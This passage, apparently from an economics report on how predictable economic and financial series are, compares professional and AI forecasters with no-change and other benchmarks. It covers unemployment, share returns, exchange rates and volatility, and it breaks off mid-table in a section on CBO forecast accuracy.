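Stark's own check gives a similar result. Adding monthly data to the autoregression cuts the panel's lead on unemployment from 40% to 15% for the current quarter, but only from 26% to 21% at four quarters. So much of the panel's apparent skill for the current quarter comes from having seen the first month's figure, but most of its year-ahead advantage remains after adding the monthly data.

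### Being untraded is not enough

If unemployment is easier to forecast because nobody trades it, then the panel should also do well on output and inflation, which nobody trades either. At four quarters ahead, with growth and inflation scored against the first published figures, the results were:

| Series | RMSE (percentage points) | Relative to no-change | Relative to autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
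| Unemployment rate | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GDP growth | 1.78 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

Unemployment is the only one of the four on which the panel beat both benchmarks by a statistically significant margin. The panel easily beat the no-change forecast of GDP growth, but that forecast is poor, and against the autoregression the advantage was 5% and could easily have been luck. For inflation, the no-change forecast was the hard one to beat. (The panel did better on both in the current quarter, with scores of 0.68 and 0.75 against no-change.)

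The panel also had trouble forecasting housing starts, the number of new homes that builders begin each month. This is an official statistic that nobody can buy or sell, yet Stark reports that the panel's forecasts were hard to distinguish statistically from no-change forecasts.

The interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, which are traded constantly, may be an exception in the other direction too. The survey covers this rate, and Stark says in summary that the panel easily beat no-change on every variable except long-term interest rates, so it would have done so on the bill rate too. The summary is a bit loose, since it leaves out housing starts, so it is weaker evidence than a published score for the bill rate would be.

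It would make sense, though. A 10-year bond bought today will still have nine years to run next year, so a rise in long-term yields by then would hurt anyone who buys now. A three-month bill will have been repaid by then, so investors who expect short-term rates to rise next year have no reason to avoid it now, and its rate can stay low. Next year's bill rate is like the VIX in that nobody can buy it today and hold it.

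So the more useful distinction may be whether someone can buy the thing today and still own it on the forecast date, rather than whether the data are market or official. This rules out large predictable changes in 10-year yields but allows them in bill rates and unemployment. Even where such changes are possible, they may not exist, as housing starts illustrate.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

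The samples are small. Four-quarter forecasts made in successive quarters overlap, so the unemployment sample, from 1985 to 2007, covers only 23 separate years, and the bond yield sample, from 1993 to 2007, only 15. The difference in period could also favor the unemployment forecasts, because only their sample includes the recession of 1990–91 and the recovery from it.

Both samples also end before the financial crisis and the pandemic, so Stark's results cover an unusually calm period and don't show whether the panel kept its advantage on unemployment through those shocks. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* provides updated files for unemployment, the three-month bill rate and the 10-year yield. The files contain each forecast, the outcome and the benchmark forecasts, so readers can use them to extend the comparison or put all the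 series on the same dates.

The panel's early forecast for the end of 2026 looks likely to miss by a typical amount. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 37 forecasters expected unemployment to edge up from 4.4% in that quarter to 4.5% in the fourth. By the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel had lowered its forecasts to between 4.2% and 4.3%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then reported a rate of 4.1% for October and, on December 4, 4% for November. Unless the rate jumps in December, the fourth-quarter average will be close to 4.1%. The first-quarter forecast will then have been about 0.4 percentage points too high, close to the typical error of 0.47 for forecasts made that far ahead between 1985 and 2007. Repeating the 4.4% would have been slightly more accurate. But this is one forecast in one year,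 and a panel that beats a no-change forecast on average can still lose to it quite often.

### AI forecasters on shares and economic data

AI systems offer another way to compare the same forecaster on both subjects. Testing them on past events is risky because a language model may have memorized the outcomes during training. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) raises this problem about much of the work on economic forecasting. To avoid it, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) set up *ForecastBench*, a continuing test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

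Half of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms. The rest are generated automatically from five data sources, including Yahoo Finance for share prices and FRED, a large database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, for economic series. For questions from these two sources, forecasters estimate the probability that a value will be higher on a later date than on the day of the forecast. A 50% forecast is the natural equivalent of a no-change forecast here, since neither indicates a direction.

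ForecastBench scores each answer with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. The Brier Index converts the average into a scale on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100.

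Murphy (2026) reports results by source in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. His system uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to search the web, look up a series' history and revise a written summary of the evidence before answering. It does this five times per question and combines the answers. Murphy ran it on ForecastBench questions from October 26 and November 9, 2025, after the model's training data ended, and filtered later information out of the search results. The system scored 49.6 on share prices, 53.2 on FRED series and 83.0 on changes to facts in Wikipedia articles, such as whether a swimmer would still hold a world record.

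The score of 49.6 on shares is what we would expect, since other AI systems and a simple baseline also scored at chance. It is also weak evidence that the filtering worked, because a system that had access to later share prices should have scored far above 50.

An index of 53.2 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.219, or 12% less squared error than always forecasting 50%. This is weak evidence that official statistics are a little more predictable than shares, mostly because so many of the FRED questions were about market prices, including Treasury yields, the gap between corporate and government bond yields, the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound, and the Dow Jones share index. Murphy judges that of the 36 distinct series, about 18 were effectively random walks and about eight had strong trends.

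One of his examples of a trend is the six-month Treasury bill rate, which fell from about 5.25% to 3.5% between 2024 and 2026 as the Federal Reserve cut interest rates. The system's small edge on FRED may therefore come partly from short-term interest rates, like the SPF panel's apparent success with the three-month bill. Murphy thinks the edge probably came from a simple statistical estimate he supplied to the model. The estimate extrapolates the recent trend, which he weighted five times as heavily for FRED series as for shares.

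The number of questions is also small, at 40 per source. A well-calibrated forecaster with the system's FRED score would typically give probabilities of about 32% or 68%. If the system's forecasts were like this, luck alone would typically shift the average Brier score over 40 independent questions by nearly 0.03, which is close to the system's 0.031 improvement on a coin flip. Each question had up to three outcomes, after 7, 30 and 90 days, which reduces the effect of luck somewhat, but outcomes for the same series overlap.

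They also overlap across series, because Murphy used only two forecast dates and shares tend to rise and fall together. About 58% of the share questions across ForecastBench had resolved yes, but only about a third did in Murphy's sample. Someone who gave every share the usual 58% chance of rising would have scored about 47, but would have seemed skilled in a rising market.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) has a similar limitation. All the AI models it tested did worse on economics and finance than on politics, but the economics and finance category combined questions about unemployment and consumer prices with questions about which companies would go bankrupt.

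In 2024 Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and 500 members of the public to answer ForecastBench questions. On the questions generated from data, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.118, compared with 0.153 for the public and 0.138 for the best AI model. On the April 2026 leaderboard, which adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, the superforecasters' index on these questions was 63.9 and the best AI system's was 61.8.

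These scores pool shares and economic series with French temperatures, armed conflicts, chess rankings and vaccines, so a good score could come entirely from the easier sources. In Murphy's sample, someone who knew only how often each type of question resolved yes would have scored 58.3 on the pooled data questions, not far below the 62.7 of his best system. The superforecasters' 63.9 therefore doesn't show whether they could forecast unemployment or shares.

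Comparing people with machines is also difficult because the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and newer AI systems have answered different ones, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the people who run ForecastBench acknowledge the same limitation. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger rely entirely on other models to link the two sets of questions when they compare the superforecasters with GPT-4.5.

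ForecastBench could still provide a good test. Its question bank has about 165 FRED series, and an economist could separate the surveys and official counts from the interest rates, exchange rates and share indices in an afternoon. Separate scores for each group, over many forecast dates instead of two, would show whether the same forecaster, human or AI, does better on the series that aren't traded.

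## How well have share returns, exchange rates and other prices been forecast?

Economists have tried to forecast the US stock market from dividends, interest rates and dozens of other published figures. At a monthly horizon, the forecasts that work at all usually cut the squared error by less than 1%. Exchange rates are similarly hard to forecast, and so were 10-year bond yields for the SPF panel. The size of price moves is much easier to forecast than their direction.

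### The stock market as a whole

Most of this research concerns the equity premium, which is the return on shares (including dividends) minus the interest rate on short-term government debt. The benchmark is the average premium up to the date of the forecast, and the typical model is a simple regression:

equity premium next period = a + b × predictor now + error

The dividend–price ratio is a popular predictor of share returns. When it is high, shares are cheap relative to their dividends, so future returns might be better than usual. By the early 2000s, many economists considered it settled that such ratios predict returns.

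Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 17 predictors on data that ended in 2005 and in some cases began in 1872. They re-estimated each regression every year using only earlier data, starting 20 years after the data began. For annual returns, 16 of the 17 predicted worse than the historical average. The exception was the proportion of new finance that companies raise by selling shares rather than debt, which had an out-of-sample R² of 2.04%.

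Combining the predictors made the forecasts much worse. A regression on nearly all of them at once had an R² of 13.8% on the data used to fit it and −139% out of sample, so its squared error out of sample was more than double that of the historical average.

Hindsight also made a large difference. One predictor compares consumption with wealth and income, using estimated weights. Its R² was 16.8% with weights estimated from the whole sample, which no investor could have known at the time, but −4.3% with weights estimated only from past data.

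Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, replied that no sensible investor would have used these regressions so mechanically. In the early 1930s shares were very cheap relative to earnings, but the regression's coefficient was negative, so it forecast that shares would do worse than cash. Campbell and Thompson therefore replaced the forecast with the historical average when the coefficient had the wrong sign according to theory, and with zero when the forecast premium was negative.

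They tested 12 predictors of returns on the S&P 500 up to 2005, with forecasts starting in 1927 or later. Without the rules, five of the 12 beat the historical average at a monthly horizon. With them, eight did. Their results for some of the predictors that both papers tested are below, as out-of-sample R² in percent:

| Predictor | Welch and Goyal, annual | Campbell and Thompson, annual, no rules | Campbell and Thompson, annual, both rules | Campbell and Thompson, monthly, both rules |
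|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends ÷ price | −2.06 | 5.53 | 5.63 | 0.08 |
| Earnings ÷ price | −1.78 | 4.93 | 4.94 | 0.18 |
| Book value ÷ market value | −1.72 | −3.38 | 1.39 | 0.00 |
| Treasury bill rate | −3.37 | 5.54 | 7.47 | 0.55 |
| Long-term bond yield | −7.72 | −0.15 | 2.26 | 0.20 |
| Long-term minus short-term rate | −2.42 | 4.79 | 4.74 | 0.46 |
| Low-grade minus high-grade yield | −3.29 | −3.81 | −3.81 | −0.19 |
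| Inflation | −4.07 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.17 |

The rules explain little of the disagreement about annual returns. Even without them, the dividend–price ratio scores 5.53% in one paper and −2.06% in the other. Welch and Goyal forecast logarithmic returns once a year, while Campbell and Thompson forecast ordinary returns over a new 12-month period every month, and many of the forecasts start at different dates. The dividend–price ratio isn't a very robust predictor, since its score changes sign with choices like these.

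The bigger problem is that the predictors stopped working. Campbell and Thompson's best monthly forecast sets the expected return equal to the earnings yield, using average earnings over ten years, instead of estimating it by regression. Its R² was 1.33% from 1927 to 1956, 0.51% from 1956 to 1980 and 0.01% from 1980 to 2005. Welch and Goyal applied the two rules to their own monthly data and picked the five most promising predictors. Over the last 30 years of the sample, all five did worse than the historical average, by 0.4% to 1.1%. Several owed much of their earlier success to the oil shock of 1973–75, when the S&P 500 fell from 108 to 64 in under a year.

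One defense of the predictors is that out-of-sample tests are harsh. Campbell and Thompson note that a useless predictor should on average score slightly below zero, because estimating an unnecessary coefficient adds error, so even a score of zero is weak evidence of predictability. But a real and stable relationship should forecast badly at first, when there are few data to estimate it from, and better later. Welch and Goyal found the opposite pattern, which the harshness of the test does not easily explain.

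Newer predictors have not done much better. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) added 29 variables from 26 papers published since the first study and extended the data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer statistically significant predictors, even in the data used to fit them. Half of the rest did poorly out of sample.

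An earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, uses data to 2020 and includes a score for every variable. Of its 54 tests, which include some variables more than once, 16 had a positive out-of-sample R². One predictor that combines the valuations of many individual shares had an R² of 3.8% in the data used to fit it and −2.2% out of sample. The consumption–wealth variable, which was impressive with hindsight, had an out-of-sample R² of −11.6%.

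The best result was 16.7%, for predicting annual returns from the part of company profits recorded in the accounts but not yet received as cash. Investment relative to the capital stock, an old predictor, scored 2.3% for quarterly returns. Its one memorable success, according to Welch and Goyal, was in 1997, when it forecast a total premium of about −1% for 1998–2002. The historical average implied 31%, and the actual premium was −23%. These successes are worth taking seriously, but with 54 tests we should expect a few by luck.

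### What a fraction of a percent is worth

Although very low by the standards of most fields, an R² of 0.5% can be valuable in forecasting monthly share returns, because the reward for holding shares is also small compared with how much their returns fluctuate.

The standard measure of that reward is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of returns. Campbell and Thompson put it at 0.108 a month for US shares since 1871. They consider an investor who cares about the average and the variance of her return. Her best holding of shares, as a fraction of her wealth, is:

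expected premium ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

Without a forecast, she always holds the same fraction. With one, she holds more when the expected premium is high and less when it is low. Writing S for the Sharpe ratio and γ for risk aversion, her average return above cash is:

without the forecast: S² ÷ γ

with the forecast: (S² + R²) ÷ (γ × (1 − R²))

When R² and S² are both small, the forecast therefore raises the investor's average excess return by a proportion of about R² ÷ S², where S is the Sharpe ratio. The squared monthly Sharpe ratio is 1.2%, and the ten-year earnings yield had a monthly R² of 0.43% with both rules applied, so the gain is 0.43 ÷ 1.2, or 36%. With a risk aversion of three, this is about 1.7% of her wealth a year.

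To see why such a small R² matters, suppose that monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%. The average premium is then 0.54% a month, and an R² of 0.43% means that the forecast typically differs from that average by about 0.33 percentage points. An investor using the forecast would therefore expect roughly 0.2% in some months and 0.9% in others. That is a big difference in how attractive shares are, even though random movements of 5% will hide it in any given month.

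The 36% overstates how much better off she is, because she also takes more risk. By the same formulas, her return per unit of risk rises by only about 17%. The calculation also assumes that she knew in advance which predictor would work and could borrow and trade freely.

More realistic calculations give smaller gains. Campbell and Thompson simulated an investor who could hold between 0% and 150% of her wealth in shares, and calculated the annual fee she would be willing to pay for a forecast. For 1980–2005, the monthly forecast taken directly from the ten-year earnings yield was worth 0.46% a year before trading costs. The unrestricted regression on the same variable made her worse off, by the equivalent of 2.73% a year.

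The largest monthly gain Welch and Goyal found was 0.14%, from a strategy based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. About half of it came from holding a lot of shares while shares did well. A strategy based on consumption, wealth and income gained 0.06% a month if investors had the data immediately, but official statisticians publish these figures with a delay. When investors had to wait one month for the data, the gain became a loss of 0.12%.

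The same formula helps identify implausible claims of forecasting skill, since other investors would presumably notice very large gains. A monthly R² of 10% would multiply the investor's average excess return by about ten. At an annual horizon, Campbell and Thompson put the squared Sharpe ratio at 11.8%. With that ratio, an investor who could forecast annual share returns with an R² of 40%, which the SPF panel achieved for unemployment against a no-change forecast, would raise her average excess return about sevenfold.

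### Individual shares

There are far more data on individual shares than on the market as a whole, which gives a complicated model more to learn from. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu applied such models to nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. They used more than 900 inputs, including company characteristics such as size and recent returns, alone and in combination with economic variables, and kept the last 30 years of data for testing.

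An ordinary regression on all of the inputs had a monthly out-of-sample R² of −3.46%, while the best neural network reached 0.40%. Most of the improvement came from shrinking the regression's coefficients or condensing the inputs into a few combinations. Linear methods that did this scored between 0.11% and 0.27%. Allowing for nonlinear effects and interactions between inputs added the rest. The most useful inputs were familiar ones, such as recent price trends, trading volume and volatility.

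These scores use a different benchmark, a forecast of zero excess return. Using each share's average past return instead would have raised every R² by about three percentage points, because that average is so noisy. But zero is not a demanding benchmark either, because shares beat cash on average. If shares return an average of 0.8% a month more than cash, with a standard deviation of 16%, then forecasting 0.8% for every share in every month gives an R² of 0.25%, even though it doesn't distinguish between shares.

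Ranking the shares gives better evidence of skill. A portfolio that bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest, weighting larger companies more heavily, had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35. This is several times the market's ratio, although it doesn't account for trading costs. Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker later found, in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023), that much of the profit from methods like these disappears when portfolios exclude very small and financially distressed companies, whose shares are expensive to trade.

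### Do very large models help?

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou found that trading results improved as they added more inputs to their forecasting model. The inputs were random nonlinear combinations of 15 standard predictors of the whole market, and there were as many as 12,000 of them. In the most striking case, they fitted the model to only 12 months of returns at a time.

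This is surprising because the data are so limited. The monthly data that Goyal and colleagues maintain cover almost 1,200 months, from 1926 to 2024, according to *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025), so a model with 12,000 coefficients has about ten for each month of data.

Stefan Nagel offers a simpler explanation in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025). When the model is trained on 12 months of data, its forecast is a weighted average of the last 12 returns. The months when the predictors were most similar to their current values get the most weight, and these are usually the latest months because the predictors change slowly. A strategy based on the forecasts therefore buys after the market has risen and trades less when the market is volatile. This strategy happened to do well historically, but the model would have produced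 it whether or not the data supported it.

Adding variables can also improve forecasts even when the variables contain no information. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) adds columns of random noise to the Welch–Goyal predictors. When there are more variables than observations, many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly, and the usual method is to use the set with the smallest coefficients. The noise columns then absorb much of the random variation in returns, so the coefficients on the real predictors shrink towards zero. Averaging over many draws of the noise removes the noise's own effect on the forecast.

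The result is close to ridge regression, a standard way of making a model's forecasts less extreme. Campbell and Thompson's rules have a similar effect because they rule out a regression's most extreme forecasts. So a large model may beat a small one simply because its forecasts are less extreme, and a fair test should compare it with a small model whose forecasts have been moderated to the same degree.

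### What happens after publication

A predictor of share returns can fail after publication because it never really predicted them, or because investors read the paper and trade on it. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tried to separate these explanations in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They measured the return from betting on each of 97 published predictors of which shares would do better than others. They did this for three periods: the original study's sample, the gap between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication.

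Returns were 26% lower in the gap before publication and 58% lower after it. A strategy that earned 1% a month in the original study would therefore have earned about 0.74% in the gap and 0.42% after publication. The 26% fall is a rough upper limit on the effect of chance findings, because some of it may reflect investors who learned of the result early. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors trading on the research. The decline was larger for predictors that had looked more profitable, and smaller for those concentrated in shares that are costly to trade.

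This roughly fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument. Traders remove most of the profit from a known pattern but leave the part that would cost too much to collect. The average return after publication was still above zero, so the research had some value.

### A live test

Tests on past data always leave some doubt about whether the researcher already knew what would work. The M6 competition, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran from March 2022 to February 2023, avoided this problem by asking for forecasts in advance. It covered 50 large US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares, bonds or other assets). Every four weeks, each team gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth and so on.

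Giving each fifth a probability of 20% scored 0.16, where lower is better. Fewer than a quarter of the 163 teams beat that score over the year, and the best team improved on it by about 2%.

Even this small improvement does not require knowing which assets will go up. Volatile assets finish near the top or the bottom more often than stable ones. Suppose half of the assets are stable, with probabilities of 15%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 15% for the five groups, and half are volatile, with 25%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 25%. Someone who knew only which assets were volatile would score 0.158, a 1.25% improvement, which is more than half of the winning margin.

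The teams also submitted portfolios, and the accuracy of a team's forecasts had little connection to how well its investments did. One year is too short to identify good investors, so this is weaker evidence than the forecasting result, but it suggests that most of the teams had no large, exploitable advantage.

### Exchange rates

In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies: Do They Fit Out of Sample?* (1983), Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared the leading economic models of exchange rates with a no-change forecast. The forecasts covered the dollar against the German mark, the yen, the pound and an average of currencies, up to 12 months ahead. The no-change forecast did at least as well as the models.

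The models even had an unfair advantage. They predicted exchange rates from variables such as interest rates and the money supply, and Meese and Rogoff used the actual later values of these variables, which someone forecasting in 1979 would have had to guess.

Thirty years later, Barbara Rossi reviewed the research that followed in *Exchange Rate Predictability* (2013). She found that whether exchange rates can be forecast depends on the predictor, the horizon, the period, the model and the test. Simple models did best, particularly those based on how central banks set interest rates or on a country's foreign assets and debts. The hardest benchmark to beat was still a forecast that the rate would not change.

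Engel, Mark and West (2008), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, argue that losing to a no-change forecast does not refute the standard exchange rate models. These models imply that exchange rates should move almost randomly, because the rates depend heavily on what people expect to happen later. The three economists also criticize testing the models with the actual later values of their explanatory variables, because rewriting a model in an algebraically equivalent form can make its out-of-sample fit arbitrarily better or worse. They found some forecasting power at longer horizons when they estimated many currencies together.

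More recent data are kinder to the models. Engel and Wu (2025), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, explain monthly changes in the dollar with interest rates, inflation, the US trade balance, and measures of financial stress and of demand for safe dollar assets. Their R² for each currency is:

| Currency against the dollar | 1973–1998 | 1999–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar | 0.05 | 0.38 |
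| Canadian dollar | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Norwegian krone | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Euro (German mark before 1999) | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Swedish krona | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| British pound | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| New Zealand dollar | 0.05 | 0.24 |

(The earlier regressions leave out the demand for safe dollar assets because data were lacking.) These figures are for changes, not levels, so they are not inflated in the way that makes a no-change forecast of a share price look very accurate. The model does much worse on the Swiss franc and the yen, with R² values of 0.11 and 0.08, and some of its coefficients for those currencies have the wrong sign. Engel and Wu think the model's fit generally improved because central banks became more credible about controlling inflation. Markets now expect high inflation to lead to higher interest rates, which strengthens the currency.

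They also repeated Meese and Rogoff's exercise, fitting the model to 20 years of data at a time and predicting the following month, from 1993 to 2023. In the early years the model did significantly better than a no-change forecast only for the Canadian dollar. By 2023 it did so for all seven currencies in the table. Leaving out the 2008–09 financial crisis weakens the result but does not overturn it, although the model then does not significantly beat the no-change forecast for the pound until 2020.

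But the model explains October's exchange rate with October's interest rates, which is not forecasting, as Engel and Wu say. When the US real interest rate rises by one percentage point, for example, the dollar typically gains 2.3% against the euro in the same month. To profit from that, someone would need to know next month's interest rate change before the market does.

The test they use is also lenient. It allows for the errors that come from estimating a model's coefficients, so a model can pass even if its actual errors are no smaller than those of a no-change forecast. That allowance is reasonable for deciding whether the variables matter, but less so for choosing a forecast.

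Some of the inputs are available in advance. One is the real exchange rate, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries and tends to return slowly to its average. For the euro, an estimated 2% or so of the gap closes each month. If the euro is 10% too expensive by this measure, that lowers the model's forecast for next month by 0.2%. Ordinary monthly movements are perhaps ten times as large, so the effect would be very hard to detect in a test of monthly forecasts. It adds up over several years, though, which may be why Engel, Mark and West had more success at long horizons.

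### How much prices will move

Large price movements tend to follow large price movements, in either direction. Robert Engle's work on this in 1982 led to a family of models that forecast volatility, of which the best known is Tim Bollerslev's GARCH model of 1986. With made-up but fairly typical numbers for a share index, and returns in percent, it looks like this:

tomorrow's variance = 0.02 + 0.08 × (today's return)² + 0.90 × today's variance

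On average the variance is 1, so a typical daily movement is 1%. Suppose the index falls by 4% on a day when the forecast variance was 1. The forecast variance for tomorrow is then 0.02 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.90 × 1, or 2.2, which means a typical movement of about 1.5%. If returns follow a normal distribution, the chance of a further fall of more than 3% increases from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 46. The chance of a rise of more than 3% increases by the same amount. The extra variance then shrinks by 2% a day, so half of it is gone after about seven weeks.

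These volatility models forecast better than early tests suggested. Those tests compared the forecasts with the squared return on the following day, and the R² was often below 10%. Torben Andersen and Tim Bollerslev explained the low figures in *Answering the Skeptics* (1998). A single day's return is a very noisy measure of that day's volatility, because prices can swing widely during the day and still end close to where they started. With normally distributed returns, even a perfect forecast of the variance would have an R² below one third.

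Andersen and Bollerslev instead measured each day's volatility from price changes every five minutes. Judged against this better measure, the same kind of forecast explained close to half of the variation in the volatility of the dollar–mark exchange rate. The forecasts scored higher only because the data used to judge them had improved. Sampling error similarly makes one-month forecasts of unemployment look less accurate, but more frequent measurements can't be used to correct it.

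Volatility forecasts are judged here against average volatility, not a no-change forecast, so much of their success comes from volatility's tendency to stay near its recent level. Forecasts of the direction of prices have had no comparable success, and that direction shows almost no persistence from one day or month to the next.

Volatility can be predictable even if Samuelson's argument holds, because the argument concerns only the expected change in a price. Traders who expect a share to rise or fall by 10% tomorrow with equal probability have no reason to buy or sell it today, so their forecast does not move the price and remains valid. They can trade options, which gain value when volatility rises, but option prices already reflect the volatility that everyone expects.

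*Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024) notes that the historical average is still hard to beat as a forecast of the mean equity premium, but that this does not rule out predicting the premium's quantiles. One such quantile is the return that the market will fall short of only 5% of the time. In the example above, that return goes from −1.6% on a normal day to −2.4% after the crash, while the expected return does not change. A bank can therefore usefully forecast how much it could lose tomorrow without being able to predict whether the market will go up.

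Volatility could still help to predict direction if investors demanded a higher return for holding shares when markets are volatile. Welch and Goyal tested this by including the recent variance of share returns among their predictors. Its out-of-sample R² was −0.8% for monthly returns and −27% for annual ones, mostly because of very bad forecasts between 1930 and 1933.

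## How well has the unemployment rate been forecast, and by what methods?

Professional forecasters have usually beaten a forecast of no change in US unemployment over the next year or so. Their typical error is about 0.1 percentage points for the current quarter, 0.8 points a year ahead and 1.9 points three years ahead. At three years, they do no better than guessing the long-run average. A simple model with four inputs has done about as well as the forecasters. Machine learning may do better, but the evidence is mixed, and one month, April 2020, dominates some of it.

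### The Federal Reserve's staff and other forecasters

Economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board prepare a forecast before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, compared the staff with several other groups of forecasters from 1996 to 2015. One was the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The RMSEs for unemployment in the fourth quarter of a year, in percentage points, were:

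| Quarters ahead | Fed staff | Blue Chip | SPF | Average of all comparable forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.45 | – | – | 1.49 |
| 12 | – | – | – | 1.90 |

(The paper prints the average for three quarters ahead as 1.53. This must be a misprint, because the figures behind it run from 0.41 to 0.61. The figure for twelve quarters comes from the White House's forecasts alone.)

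The Fed staff were slightly more accurate than the two private surveys at every horizon where all three appear, probably in part because of timing. The staff usually finish their fourth-quarter forecast in mid-December, when they already know November's unemployment rate, while the SPF panel answers about a month earlier. For unemployment, Reifschneider and Tulip could reject the hypothesis that all forecasters were equally accurate only for forecasts made in the fourth quarter. They conclude that the forecasters are equally good for practical purposes.

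The forecasters also tend to make similar errors. Across the economic variables in the study, the correlation between two forecasters' errors was typically between 0.85 and 0.98, so consulting a second forecaster adds little. In *Assessing forecast accuracy in the face of varying forecast difficulty*, Bland (2026) ranked 151 members of the SPF panel after adjusting for how hard each period was to forecast. Most of the differences in accuracy between them could have been due to chance.

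*US unemployment rate* (Baghestani and AbuAl-Foul, 2023) gives better evidence on timing because it separates the staff's early and late forecasts in each quarter from 1983 to 2018. Private forecasters answered near the end of the second month. The staff's third-month forecasts had significantly smaller squared errors than the private ones, but the staff's forecasts from around the first month had no clear advantage. Both the staff and the private forecasters beat the naïve benchmark.

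The Fed's staff have also forecast unemployment more accurately than simple models that use only its past values. *Forecasting U.S. Economic Activity with a Small Information Set* (Cooper, Olivei and Rhodenhiser, 2025) cites an earlier comparison by Andrew Chang and Tyler Hanson, in which at least one simple benchmark generally matched the Fed's forecasts of economic activity a year ahead, except those of unemployment.

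### The error ranges that the Fed publishes

FOMC members publish their own projections four times a year. Since 2007 they have also said whether they consider these more or less uncertain than usual. Reifschneider and Tulip explain that "usual" means the average RMSE of private and government forecasters over the previous 20 years. The committee also prints the resulting error ranges in its minutes, although Money and Banking's *Communicating Monetary Policy Uncertainty* describes them as "largely overlooked".

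The June 2026 projections show how wide such ranges are. The midpoints below are halfway between the highest and lowest projections and come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate, Range, Midpoint*. The errors come from second-quarter forecasts from 1996 to 2015, so the committee's own ranges, which use more recent years, will differ somewhat.

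| Fourth quarter of | Midpoint (%) | Typical error (points) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.45 | 0.39 | 4.1 to 4.8 |
| 2027 | 4.30 | 1.26 | 3.0 to 5.6 |
| 2028 | 4.20 | 1.80 | 2.4 to 6.0 |

If errors are normally distributed around zero, the outcome should fall inside such a range about two-thirds of the time. The 2026 figure will probably be about 4.1%, at the bottom of its range.

The range for 2028 can't be right. Unemployment of 2.4% would be lower than in any month since the monthly series began in 1948, whereas rates well above 6% have been common. Unemployment can rise much further from 4% than fall, so a sensible range would extend further up than down. An RMSE can't show this asymmetry because it treats errors in both directions alike.

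The errors are also large compared with how much unemployment varies. From 1996 to 2015, the standard deviation of the fourth-quarter rate was 1.8 points, so always predicting the average for those 20 years would have given an RMSE of 1.8. Measured against that prediction, the forecasters' R² was about 80% at four quarters, 31% at eight and −11% at twelve. The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because a no-change forecast would also score well. The −11% somewhat understates the forecasters' skill, because nobody could have known the average in advance. Still, Reifschneider and Tulip conclude that forecasts at the longer horizons explain little if any of the variation.

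The measured accuracy of unemployment forecasts also depends on the years chosen. Errors rose substantially after the financial crisis, so using a 20-year window that includes 2008 means implicitly assuming that such a crisis happens once every 20 years.

### The Congressional Budget Office's record

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts the economy every winter as a basis for its federal budget projections, and it reviews the accuracy of its forecasts. CBO (2023) compared the forecast average of each variable over the first two and the first five calendar years with the actual average. A positive average error below means the forecasts were too high.

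| Variable | Two-year RMSE | Two-year average error | Five-year RMSE | Five-year average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
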